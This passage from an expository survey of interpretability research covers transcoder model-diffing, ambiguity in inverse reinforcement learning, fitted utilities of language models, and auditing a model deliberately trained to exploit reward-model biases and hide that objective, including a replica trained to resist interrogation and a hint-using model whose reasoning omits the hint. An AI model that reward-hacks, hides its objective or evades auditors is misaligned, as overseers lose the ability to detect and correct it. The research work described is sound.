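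In *Believe it or Not*, Singhal and Kumar tested this on a version of Gemma 3 1B that they had fine-tuned on multiple-choice questions containing hints about the answer. They used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several of a model's answers to the same question and reinforces the better ones. The fine-tuned model answered 98% of questions correctly with hints and 38% without, but its written reasoning never mentioned a hint.

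McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) had already released cross-layer transcoders for Gemma 3 1B in *Gemma Scope 2*. Singhal and Kumar applied transcoders trained on the unmodified model to the fine-tuned one and treated poor reconstruction as a sign of new computation. The failures were concentrated in layers 20 to 23, near the end of the network. Two features that were never active in the original model were active in the fine-tuned one on every prompt they tested. The pattern of failures was almost the same whether the hint was right or wrong (correlation 0.971).

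Singhal and Kumar take this correlation as proof that the model has a mechanism for concealing hints regardless of their content. But they also found that the part of the signal specific to hints was about ten times smaller than the total change from fine-tuning, and that the transcoders could not distinguish reading a hint from harmless changes in format. If the general change varies across layers with a standard deviation of 10, and each type of hint adds independent variation with a standard deviation of 1, the patterns for two types of hint would correlate at 100 ÷ 101, or 0.99. We would therefore expect a correlation like 0.971 even without a concealment mechanism. A feature that is active on every prompt could likewise reflect a new format.

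Ordinary fine-tuning can also cause mismatches late in a network. *DLM-Scope* (2026) studied sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct a model's activations. It used Dream-7B, a language model that generates text by filling in masked words. Autoencoders trained on the base model transferred well to the instruction-tuned version at five of the six layers tested, but not at the deepest. A better control for the hint experiment would be a second Gemma model that had the same training without hints. Mismatches found only in the model trained with hints would then be more likely to involve the hints.

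Where a failure appears is only a rough guide to where the model changed. Features in a cross-layer transcoder also write to later layers, so a change in layer 5 can cause an error in layer 20. Single-fact edits to MLP weights, as in the *Circuit-Diff* experiments, are easier to locate because they leave most other behaviour unchanged.

Even if a transcoder still reconstructs the new model well, something important may have changed. Attention heads could learn to copy a hinted answer, and transcoders do not model attention. The MLPs could also use their existing features in new ways. *Gemma Scope* (2024) replaced an instruction-tuned model's activations with autoencoder reconstructions and found that autoencoders trained on the base model harmed its predictions only slightly more than those trained on the tuned model. The paper suggests that fine-tuning mostly changes the weight given to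 old features. If so, a model could acquire a harmful habit without causing many reconstruction failures.

Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, instead trained new transcoders on the difference between two models, so that at each layer

MLP_tuned(x) ≈ MLP_base(x) + T(x)

where T is the transcoder. The base model was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and the tuned one was a version that had learned to reason at length from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. With the new transcoders added to the base MLPs, and every other part taken from the tuned model, the combined model's top token differed from the tuned model's 9–14% of the time. Without the transcoders, it differed 28.5% of the time.

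An automated classifier labelled only 8.6% of a sample of the new features as directly related to reasoning behaviour, so here too the behaviour of interest seems to account for a small part of what fine-tuning changed. Hu and colleagues traced hesitation words such as "wait" to about 5,600 features, or 2.4% of the total. Suppressing these features in the tuned model itself made its answers shorter and only slightly less accurate. This is better evidence than a reconstruction failure because it shows what the features do in the model they are meant to explain.

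### What similar training is worth

Among separately trained models, belonging to the same family made little difference. On BoolQ, the median attribution fidelity was 0.49 within families and 0.44 between them, and prediction fidelity was about the same for both. The highest attribution fidelity, 0.83, was between Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.3 at 70 billion parameters, which are successive versions of one model. In the subliminal learning experiments, too, sharing a pretrained model mattered much more than similar training.

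Finding a mechanism in an open model is evidence that a closed model uses it too, and the strength of that evidence depends on how often similarly trained models share the mechanism. If half of such models use a mechanism M, and any two of them either both use it or both lack it 70% of the time, finding M in one raises the probability that another uses it from 0.5 to 0.7. An investigator can estimate these rates by looking for M in several open models from different families. The estimate will be less reliable if the closed model is much larger or was trained differently after pretraining.

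Similar training therefore gives an investigator a reason to test a hypothesis on the closed model, and the open model can sometimes indicate where the hypothesis is likely to be right. Chlenski and colleagues ranked the BoolQ questions by how much Qwen 2.5-14B's answer depended on a single sentence in the passage. In the top third, Qwen's most influential sentence was also GPT-4o's 82% of the time, compared with 47% for the other questions. For the same top third, picking the sentence that shared the most words with the question would match GPT-4o's 63% of the time, and picking at random would match it 29% of the time. Qwen's confidence in its answers did not help identify these questions.

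The method worked mainly where Qwen answered "true", probably because one sentence often states a true answer outright, while a "false" answer may depend on what the passage leaves out. The method was least useful for explaining a closed model's mistakes. When one of the six closed or remotely queried models was wrong and Qwen was right, the two models' most influential sentences matched only 40–49% of the time, even in the top third. When both gave the same wrong answer, the sentences matched 66–80% of the time. An investigator has to query the closed model to know which case applies.

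## Reward functions fitted to an agent's behaviour

In some surrogates, the part people can read is a goal. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with a record of what an agent does, assumes that the agent chooses well, and looks for a reward function that would make this behaviour the best available. People then interpret the reward function as what the agent wants. In ordinary reinforcement learning, by contrast, a designer supplies the reward and training finds the behaviour.

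Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an agent with three functions. The policy π gives the action the agent takes in each state. The reward R gives a number to each action in each state. The planner p turns a reward function into a policy, so that

π = p(R)

The planner accounts for all of the agent's skill, bias and forgetfulness. An observer sees only the policy, so any combination of planner and reward that produces it fits the observations perfectly.

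### Three agents that take the apple

Suppose an agent can have an apple or a pear and always takes the apple. At least three pairs of planner and reward fit:

| Agent | Reward for the apple | Reward for the pear | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximiser that values apples | 1 | 0 | Takes the option with the highest reward |
| Minimiser that disvalues apples | −1 | 0 | Takes the option with the lowest reward |
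| Creature of habit | 0 | 0 | Takes the apple whatever the rewards are |

Armstrong and Mindermann show that the same constructions work for any policy, and that every reward function fits every policy if the planner is chosen to suit. If the reward is 1 for whatever the agent does and 0 for everything else, a planner that takes the highest immediate reward reproduces the behaviour. If the sign of the reward is reversed, a planner that takes the lowest immediate reward also reproduces it, much as Anderson's sentence theory matched the picture theory by translating back and forth. An observer can also put the entire policy into the planner and set the reward to zero.

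Someone who only wants to predict what the agent will do with an apple and a pear can use any of the three. The choice matters a great deal to someone who wants to help the agent, because the maximiser would welcome more apples and the minimiser would be better off without them.

### Rewards that differ without changing the best policy

The reward remains ambiguous even if the agent is known to be a perfect maximiser. Doubling every reward changes nothing about which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that a much larger family of changes is also harmless. Give each state s any number Φ(s), called its potential, and add to the reward for moving from s to s′ by action a

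F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ, the discount factor, is the share of its value that a reward keeps for each step of delay. Over a whole sequence of states, the added terms come to

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + … = −Φ(s₀)

because every potential after the first appears once with a plus and once with a minus. (This assumes that γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded.) The total depends only on where the agent starts, so the best policy stays the best.

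For example, suppose an agent walks from the door to the kitchen and then takes an apple, which earns a reward of 1 and ends the task. Let γ be 0.9, and let the potential be 5 for the kitchen and 0 elsewhere.

| Step | Original reward | Reward with the added term |
|---|---|---|
| Door to kitchen | 0 | 4.5 |
| Taking the apple | 1 | −4 |
| Discounted total from the door | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The two reward functions make the same behaviour optimal, and would still do so if the layout of the house changed. Yet someone who read the right-hand column as a list of the agent's desires would conclude that it likes kitchens and dislikes taking apples. Ng and colleagues also showed that, without further assumptions about the environment, adding any other term can change the best policy. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends their result to the full set of transformations that preserve the best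 policies in a given task.

### Why simplicity does not pick the right pair

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that when many explanations fit, choosing the simplest does not help. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces a pair of planner and reward.

The proof starts with the simplest pair of planner and reward that fits the behaviour. One more short instruction, which applies the planner to the reward, gives the policy. A few more instructions turn the policy into the maximiser with a reward fitted to it, the corresponding minimiser, or the planner that follows the policy whatever the reward. Each of these pairs is therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest one. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward also takes only a short instruction, so the pair that correctly describes a person is about as complex as one with exactly the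 opposite reward.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the correct pair is not the simplest, but the proof does not settle this. A pair that matched our judgement of a person would have to separate what the person wants from every bias and record the size of each bias. It would have to explain why irrelevant numbers seem to shift people's offers for chocolate more than their offers for wine. The creature of habit doesn't need any of this, because its planner only has to list what the person does. The result also depends on a reasonable choice of programming language, because someone could design a language in which the correct pair has a one-character name.

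### What narrows the set

Knowing how an agent falls short of perfect rationality helps. A common assumption is that it chooses noisily, so that

P(apple) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(R_apple − R_pear) / T))

where T sets the amount of noise. If the agent takes the apple 73% of the time, the difference in reward divided by T must be 1. The difference is therefore 1 if T is 1, and 2 if T is 2. A negative T describes the minimiser, and T = −1 gives a difference of −1. The choices fix only the ratio, so an observer has to learn T, including its sign, from something else. The formula also misleads when an agent's errors are systematic. Someone who repeatedly forgets their umbrella would seem to enjoy getting wet.

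Watching an agent in several environments rules out many reward functions if the agent is rational. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* cites two studies in which combining behaviour from several tasks reduced the ambiguity. But Armstrong and Mindermann point out that no number of environments is enough when the agent's rationality is unknown. An agent that disvalues apples but minimises its reward takes the apple in every environment, just as a reward maximiser that values apples does.

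An investigator can also test a goal claim by changing the route to the outcome, for example by moving the apple out of its usual bowl. An agent with a simple habit of reaching for that bowl would miss the apple. A more elaborate habit could include a rule for this case, and another for an apple in a locked box. The test is informative only if we assume that a habit cannot contain rules for situations the agent has never met. This assumption about the planner is reasonable for a habit learned by repetition.

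Changing the route does not rule out the minimiser, which follows the apple as reliably as the maximiser does. To reject it, we have to assume that agents tend to get what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, and argue that people must share some of them because they often agree about each other's preferences and mistakes.

### Utility functions for language models

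Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, fitted similar surrogates to language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as a 10% fall in global poverty or receiving a kayak. They showed models two outcomes at a time and asked which state of the world they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They showed each pair in both orders and, in most experiments, asked each question ten times. They tested 18 open models and five proprietary ones.

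They then gave each outcome x a utility drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x), so that

P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, not a potential. If the mean for x is higher by 1 and the variances sum to 1, the model should choose x 84% of the time.

The fitted utilities predicted withheld choices better for larger models. For the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Choosing by coin flip would produce cycles in a quarter of triples. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, and the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

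Some of the fitted values were disturbing. To compare lives in different countries, the researchers fitted a curve of the form

U(N lives) = a ln N + b

for each country and looked for numbers of lives with equal utility. If a is 1 for two countries and b is 2.3 higher for one of them, a single life there has the same utility as ten in the other, because ln 10 is 2.3. For GPT-4o, about ten American lives had the same utility as one Japanese life.

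### Whether one utility function fits

Mazeika and colleagues checked whether superficial changes altered the results. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini correlated strongly across seven languages, and across versions of the question with different wording, typing errors or option labels. The order of the options mattered more. When GPT-4o had no confident preference, it often chose "A" in both orders, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to choose "B". The researchers interpret this as a way of expressing indifference, and averaging the two orders made the utilities fit better. But averaging also records a tie when position alone decided the answer.

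Others have found language models' judgements less stable. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, cite earlier studies in which wording, option order or the choice of comparison changed the answers. They asked whether the inconsistency disappears when the wording stays the same. They gave seven open models every pair of items from sets of 50, in four wordings and both orders. Two tasks had correct answers (which city has more people, and which isotope has the longer half-life) and two did not (which joke is funnier, and whom a runaway car should hit).

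The researchers tested a condition stricter than the absence of cycles. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A should beat C at least as often as the more frequent of those two results. In nearly every case, the models violated this condition more than a single noisy ranking would allow, and they still did when the researchers looked at one wording and one order at a time.

This does not necessarily contradict Mazeika and colleagues' utility model, because the test assumes equally noisy utilities for all items, while their model gives each outcome its own variance. If A, B and C have means of 2, 1 and 0 and variances of 3.9, 0.1 and 0.1, A beats B 69% of the time and B beats C 99% of the time, but A beats C only 84% of the time. Cycles are harder to accommodate, because the outcome with the higher mean wins more than half the time whether or not the variances are equal. Chawla and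 colleagues give an example from GPT-OSS 20B, which would sacrifice a male athlete before a male executive and the executive before an old woman, but the old woman before the athlete.

Chawla and colleagues suggest that each model behaves as if it had several consistent rankings and drew on a different one from answer to answer, but they make no claim about mechanism. A mixture of rankings often predicted choices better than a single one. For the car dilemmas, the effective number of rankings ranged from 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B. In recovery tests on simulated data, however, the method was reliable only up to four rankings. The effective number was also 4.9 for OLMo 3 7B on city populations, where conflicting values cannot explain the result.

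Numerical answers can be inconsistent too. If a person would pay $10 for a mug and $4 for a pen, they should pay $6 to swap the pen for the mug. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked language models for such amounts and concluded that no single utility function could faithfully summarise the answers. The models were judging what a person would pay, so the finding is evidence about their consistency and not about what they themselves might want.

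### Reconstructing the reward used in training

Other researchers try to recover the reward that a developer used to train a model. Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, made an early attempt with two small Pythia models that they had trained with a known reward to avoid toxic text. They fitted a linear reward to a model's hidden states so that it scored non-toxic text above toxic text. The fitted rewards classified sentences with 84% and 89% accuracy. They took the examples for this fit from sentences already labelled as toxic or non-toxic, so some of the accuracy may come from the labels rather than from anything the models had learned. Eight versions of the reward for the smaller model performed about equally well but assigned quite different scores, with some mainly penalising toxic text and others mainly rewarding harmless text.

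Later work addresses this ambiguity more directly. *Learning from Failures* (Patel, Bou et al., 2025) concentrates on pairs of texts that the recovered reward ranks wrongly or scores almost equally, since these are the most informative. *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel et al., 2025) infers a probability distribution over rewards and narrows it with five rounds of data. The paper tests each round's average reward by using it to train a model. The model trained with the first round's reward learned to avoid toxic words by producing incoherent fragments, while rewards from later rounds reduced toxicity about as well as the true reward. A reward can therefore fit the recorded behaviour and still fail once training pushes a model towards new outputs. The method also considers only linear rewards, even if the true reward is not linear.

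Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, compare a model's outputs before and after training. Developers commonly train a model to maximise reward minus β times its divergence from the starting model. The best policy for that objective satisfies

R(x, y) = β log(P_after(y) / P_before(y)) + a constant that depends only on the prompt x

for each reply y. If training makes one reply three times as likely and another half as likely, their rewards differ by β ln 6, or about 1.8β. Beigi and colleagues estimated such rewards from samples of Llama-2-7B trained with five known reward models. The rank correlation with the true reward was between 0.81 and 0.89. They also trained new models on the recovered rewards, and a GPT-4 judge preferred these models' replies to the original's 46–49% of the time, where 50% would mean it had no preference.

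This is a fairly successful recovery test for rewards of this kind. But the close match in replies adds little evidence that the recovered reward is correct, because a method that trained directly on the two models' outputs, without a separate reward, scored 49.6%.

### Training reward and goal

Beigi and colleagues describe their method as recovering the objective a model has internalised, but their experiments compare the result only with the training reward. That reward is a number developers use to adjust the model's weights, and it is distinct from any goal the finished model may have.

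An agent's goal can differ from the reward it was trained on, even when training goes perfectly. Suppose a designer rewards an agent for collecting apples, and during training every apple is in a red bowl. An agent that seeks apples and an agent that heads for red bowls earn the same reward. Inverse reinforcement learning could recover the designer's reward exactly from either agent's training record, but that reward would be the wrong description of the second agent's goal. Putting an apple in a blue bowl would expose the mistake.

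There may also be no goal to recover. The formula Beigi and colleagues use assigns a reward to the difference between any two models, whatever caused it. In *Beyond Imitation*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) prove that supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to copy examples, is a special case of inverse reinforcement learning. They extract a reward for every token from models trained this way and use it to improve them. Being able to extract a reward is not evidence that a model pursues a goal, because the same procedure would give a reward for a model that only imitates.

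### A summary of choices or something inside the model

A fitted utility function can also be just a compact summary of a model's answers. A single ranking accounted for Gemma 3 12B's answers about half-lives, but that doesn't suggest Gemma wants isotopes to last longer. A model's choices between states of the world could be consistent for the same reason, if it were judging how good each outcome sounds. Coherent choices are about as likely if the model is doing this as if it has goals, so coherence does little to show which is true.

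Fitted utilities can also describe a character the model is playing. Mazeika and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B to answer as various American politicians and fitted utilities to each. The utilities for the simulated Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, and those for Sanders and Donald Trump at 0.13. The model's weights were the same throughout, so these utilities depended on the prompt as well as the model.

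Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether preferred outcomes motivate a model. The utilities they fitted to seven models predicted 94.4% of withheld choices. They then asked the same models to write essays, translations, grant abstracts and technical incident reports for a competition, and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their entry won. Other language models, which were not told what the sponsor had promised, judged pairs of entries.

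| Difference between the two prompts | How often the judges preferred the first version |
|---|---|
| An outcome the model ranked high, against one it ranked low | 51.2% |
| "World-class" writer, against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Strong appeal for effort, against none | 76.8% |
| Harmful cause, against no cause | 40.5% |

Good writing would bring about the promised outcome, so a model acting to achieve that outcome should have written better. The models could have done so, since an appeal for effort improved their work. They did no better when Zhou and Ackerman let them reason before writing essays. It remains possible that the models did not believe the sponsor. The models wrote worse for harmful causes, which shows that a stated consequence can affect their work, but the researchers had picked causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid. Zhou and Ackerman did not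 test the most advanced models, and they cite a study in which models' preferences did predict the models' advice about donations. Their result is evidence against interpreting these utilities as general motives, but not against every goal a model might have.

Evidence that a model represents a utility has to come from inside the model. Mazeika and colleagues trained linear probes, simple formulas that predict an outcome's utility from the model's activations as it processes a description of that outcome. In larger models, the probes predicted choices nearly as well as utilities fitted directly to the choices. The activations therefore contain information about utility, but so would those of a model that had only learned how much people like various outcomes. The model also may not use this information, as with Centaur and the brain scans.

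One could test this by changing the model's activations to lower the probe's utility for x by 1. If the model had chosen x over y 84% of the time, then by the formula above that rate should fall to 50%, and the model should also choose x less often over every other outcome. If this happened while the model's factual statements about x stayed the same, it would be good evidence that the model represents a utility and uses it to choose. It would also be evidence of a goal if the same change altered what the model does to bring x about in tasks that never ask which outcome it prefers.

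## Looking for a hidden objective in a language model

A recovery test for goal claims needs a model whose goal is already known. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) describes one such model. Anthropic trained it to pursue an objective and conceal it, then had auditors try to identify the objective. Other researchers have since used the same model, or a replica, to test methods for reading a model's internals.

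The planted objective was to exploit a reward model, a second network that scores a language model's replies during training. Developers build reward models to predict which replies people will prefer. The predictions have flaws, and a language model can earn high scores by exploiting those flaws.

### Planting the objective

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) summarises how a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku was trained in two stages. The model first learned from text that included documents about an invented University of Oxford study. The study listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share, such as liking chocolate in recipes and disliking advice to see a doctor. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning then taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences while concealing that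 it was doing so.

The other preferences served as a test, and training never rewarded the model for acting on them. One was to follow a requested poem with a rhyme about the poem itself, and another was to urge people to call 911 when a conversation touched on the law. Lindsey and colleagues report that the model still came to act on these preferences more often as the second stage went on, and also on new ones described in the prompt.

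This comes close to meeting the condition for a goal claim. A model with 47 separate habits would not be expected to add rhymes, whereas a model whose goal was a high score would add them after reading that reward models rate them highly. But a model could also have learned a broader habit of doing whatever a text says reward models rate highly, without having a high score as its goal. One test would be to tell the model that a different reward model, without these biases, will score its reply. If its goal is a high score, it should then stop adding rhymes.

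How a model is trained affects whether it acquires anything general. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the procedure on the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B. When they trained it on pairs of higher- and lower-scoring replies, it also began to exploit the biases they had held out. When they trained it only to imitate high-scoring replies, it generalised less well. Two models trained on the same documents and similar examples can therefore end up with different objectives.

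Sheshadri and colleagues then trained the model to resist questioning. An automated interrogator wrote conversations meant to draw out a confession, and the model learned to prefer replies that didn't reveal its secret. Afterwards it almost never confessed, even when the interrogator already knew the secret.

### What the auditors could use

Four human teams investigated the original model. People can attempt such an audit only once, because afterwards they know the answer, so researchers at Anthropic repeated it with AI agents. The agents could talk to the model, search its training data and inspect its internal features. According to *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a single agent identified the objective in 13% of runs. Agents often fixated on an early hypothesis, and pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%.

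Interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data were both key to success, but their roles overlapped. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recount that agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder, the interpretability tool, when it was trained on the same data as the altered model, and failed with one whose training data lacked the Oxford documents. They raise the concern that such an autoencoder works partly as an elaborate search engine. An auditor looks up a feature that is active when the model recommends chocolate, and the texts that activate it most are the incriminating documents.

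A feature tied to those documents is active while the model is writing about soup, and this activity is the evidence about the model's internals. The documents themselves show only what the model has read.

The original model's outputs also contained clues to its hidden objective. When Marks and colleagues had it write the user's side of a conversation, 1.2% of the samples revealed something about reward-model biases. When they had it continue a text that described the assistant in the third person, 11.4% did. At that rate, an auditor who drew 20 samples would have a 91% chance of seeing at least one such sample. The auditor could therefore have found a strong clue without access to the weights.

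Both techniques essentially failed on the Llama replica after it was trained to conceal its objective. Sheshadri and colleagues then tried a sparse autoencoder that other researchers had trained on the ordinary Llama model, without the Oxford documents. Among the 20 features most active at the start of the assistant's turn, they found one that was active both when the model exploited a bias and on the documents describing the biases. In the unaltered model, this feature responds mainly to technical text, including chemistry and machine learning. Sheshadri and colleagues knew the objective when they chose this feature, and they are unsure whether it would have helped an auditor who didn't know it.

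### Attribution graphs of the altered model

Lindsey and colleagues applied attribution graphs, which diagram a replacement model's computation, to the model from the original audit. They trained a new cross-layer transcoder with 10 million features on the altered model. The transcoder's training text included the Oxford documents but no conversations or examples of the biased replies. This transcoder could therefore learn features for the planted material, unlike the one Singhal and Kumar carried over from an unmodified Gemma.

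In ordinary text, one feature was active almost only on mentions of the Oxford study or its biases. The researchers then gave the model 100 short questions and statements laid out as a conversation with an assistant, and the feature was active on all 100. When they removed the conversational layout and kept the words, it was active on one, a request for a poem. Five related features were active on 19% to 100% of the conversations and on at most 3% of the plain versions.

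A feature that is active in every conversation cannot alone explain why the model adds a rhyme in one and a warning in another. In the graphs, the bias features combined with topic features, such as those for poetry or law, to promote particular additions. Lindsey and colleagues tested this by suppressing the bias features in the altered model.

| Behaviour | Rewarded in training? | Normally | With the bias features suppressed |
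|---|---|---|---|
| Following a poem with a rhyme about it | No | 48% | 12% |
| Mentioning 911 after a list of law schools | No | 42% | 6% |
| Encouraging the user to vote, after the same list | Yes | 56% | 0% |
| Naming the best ingredient for soup | Yes | "Chocolate" | "Vegetables" |

The first two rows are the most informative. Training had never rewarded these behaviours directly, and they depended heavily on features connected with the Oxford study. This would be surprising if the model had learned only a set of separate habits.

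In the chocolate graph, by contrast, the path through the bias features was weak, and stronger paths ran directly from ordinary recipe features to "chocolate". Lindsey and colleagues think training hardwired this association as well as strengthening the general mechanism. One model can thus contain both a habit and something more like an objective, and both can make the same word more likely.

The path through the bias features was the weaker one, but suppressing them changed the answer to "vegetables". As with the swap of Texas for California, this does not show how much the features normally contribute.

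The experiments also don't show what the bias features represent. They might represent "what earns a high score" or "how assistants like me behave". The second is possible because the documents attribute the biases to every reward model, and hence to the training of many assistants. Suppressing the features would reduce the behaviour in either case.

### Putting activations into English

Someone has to interpret each transcoder feature by studying the texts that activate it. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) produces an English description directly. It consists of two networks, a verbalizer and a reconstructor, both made from copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The reconstructor produces an approximation of the activation from those paragraphs alone.

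Let h be the activation, z the verbalizer's text and R(z) the reconstructor's estimate of h. Training minimises

loss = the average of |h − R(z)|²

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for texts that lead to a smaller error. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the share of variance recovered:

share recovered = 1 − loss ÷ the average of |h − m|²

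where m is the average activation. A reconstructor that ignored the text and always returned m would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If activations differ from their average by a squared distance of 0.5, a score of 0.7 leaves an average squared error of 0.15.

The NLAs for three Claude models reached between 0.6 and 0.8. Each covered a single layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through the model.

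This objective doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. Without preparation, the verbalizer produced nonsense, and in some early runs the text became garbled while the score kept rising. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both networks on summaries of the text leading up to each activation. They had Claude Opus 4.5 write these summaries by asking it to imagine what a language model would be thinking about at that point. This preparation alone gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4. During the main training, a penalty kept the verbalizer close to the style it had learned.

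The two networks could have learned to pass information through a code hidden in readable English. To check, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their paragraphs and translated them into French. The score dropped only slightly, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

### Invented detail

NLA descriptions often contain false statements. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared such statements with the source text and found that general themes were more reliable than names or quotations. Statements that recurred at several nearby tokens were also more likely to be true. They advise reading the descriptions for themes and confirming anything important by another method.

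Deleting a true statement from a description usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to identify individual false statements. The rate of false statements stayed roughly flat during training, even as reconstruction improved.

All these checks apply to statements about the text the model was reading. An auditor cares more about statements such as "the model is trying to mislead the grader", but no source text can confirm those, so the checks give no error rate for them.

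In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) built tests with known answers for Qwen3-8B, a small open model. In one, Qwen had to identify a writer's native language, a blogger's age group or the period of a book. With almost all of 32 wordings of the question, it did better when given natural language autoencoder (NLA) descriptions of its own activations than when given the text itself. The activations evidently held information that Qwen could not report when asked directly.

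Another of their tests comes closer to testing a claim about a model's goals. Qwen saw 31 multiple-choice questions, with a mark beside the correct option in the first 30 and beside a wrong one in the last. When Qwen got the last question wrong, the researchers removed the misleading mark and asked again to see whether the mark had caused the error. A judge then tried to tell from an NLA description whether it had. Performance improved over the first 100 training steps but not after that, and changes to the method that helped on most other tests did not help here.

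Bazzani and Mossing cite a related finding by Karvonen and colleagues that NLAs and several other methods that read activations were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether an edit to the prompt would change a model's behaviour. A claim that a system has a goal is partly a prediction of this kind, about what the system would do if circumstances changed.

Two other scores, on the methods behind answers to mathematics problems and on the periods of books, rose early and then fell while reconstruction kept improving. Better reconstruction therefore does not reliably indicate a more useful description. Rewarding the verbalizer for true statements reduced its errors when the researchers did this briefly at the end, but made its descriptions vague when they did it throughout.

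### Editing a description to change the model

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used descriptions to intervene on the original. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", and it normally ended the second line with "rabbit". At the line break, before it had written any of the second line, the NLA's description already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and ran both versions through the reconstructor. The difference gave them a direction:

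d = R(edited text) − R(original text)

They then changed the model's activation at the line break to

h + α |h| d ÷ |d|

where α sets the strength. With a strong enough push, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit succeeded about half the time, and some completions were odd or incoherent.

This is evidence that the model's state at the line break influences the rhyme. It is weaker evidence of a plan, because the edited text contains the word "mouse", and the added direction may have made that word more likely wherever it could fit. Replacing the whole activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it worked consistently on Claude 3.5 Haiku at the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had located the planning.

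In a second experiment, the researchers edited the NLA descriptions without naming the new answer. The prompt began with a line of code that rewarded even numbers, and the user then asked for a random odd number. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Without the line of code, it always gave an odd one. The researchers took NLA descriptions at the character that closed the line of code, changed "reward" to "penalty", and added the resulting direction at that character only. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did when they added a random direction in the same way, and it still always answered with a number.

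Small changes to the prompt altered how often Opus 4.6 chose even numbers, and the researchers could not reproduce the behaviour through Anthropic's public interface.

### Three readings of the reward edit

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take the result as evidence that the description captured a belief the model held before it chose a number. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, reply that the edited state could equally be a representation of the instructions, or a disposition towards one kind of output. All three readings predict more odd numbers after the edit, so the experiment's likelihood ratio between them is close to 1.

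Two further experiments could separate them. In the first, the researchers would make the same edit and then ask the model which numbers earn a reward. In the second, they would make no edit, quote the line of code in the prompt with a note that it is false, and check whether the same state still appears.

| What the state might be | Choice of number after the edit | Answer about the reward after the edit | Present when the prompt says the rule is false? |
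|---|---|---|---|
| A belief that even numbers earn a reward | More often odd | Changes | No |
| A representation of what the prompt says | More often odd | Changes | Yes |
| A disposition to produce even numbers | More often odd | Stays the same | No |

The position of the edit is some evidence against the last interpretation. Opus 4.6 processes text in order, and the edited character, in the line of code, came before any request for a number. A disposition stored at that character would therefore have to be a general tendency to favour even numbers.

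Even if the state was a belief, that would not show that the model wanted the reward. The model might choose even numbers because it took the line of code as a hint about what its developers preferred.

### Identifying a state without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld's broader objection is that the score used to train an NLA can stay the same even when a description is wrong about what a state does. In their example, a description links a state to apologetic words such as "sorry" and explains it as the model's decision to break bad news gently. The link to apologetic words identifies the state and may be all the reconstructor needs. The explanation is a claim about what the state does, and replacing it with a false one would not change the score if the new wording led to the same reconstruction.

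*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) took activations from 40 conversations and compared the true account of each with eight rival accounts. When the rivals described other activations, the true account scored higher in all 320 comparisons. When the rivals were fluent accounts of the same activation with one, two or four claims falsified, the true account scored higher in only 56% to 64% of comparisons, against 50% for guessing. If a true account beats its false rival 60% of the time, a win has a likelihood ratio of 60 ÷ 40, or 1.5, which would raise the probability that an account is true from 0.5 to only 0.6.

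*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) likewise argues that the overall quality of a reconstruction is distinct from the faithfulness of each claim, and that in practice one can be high while the other is low.

Šekrst and Geld propose three conditions for accepting a description as an explanation:

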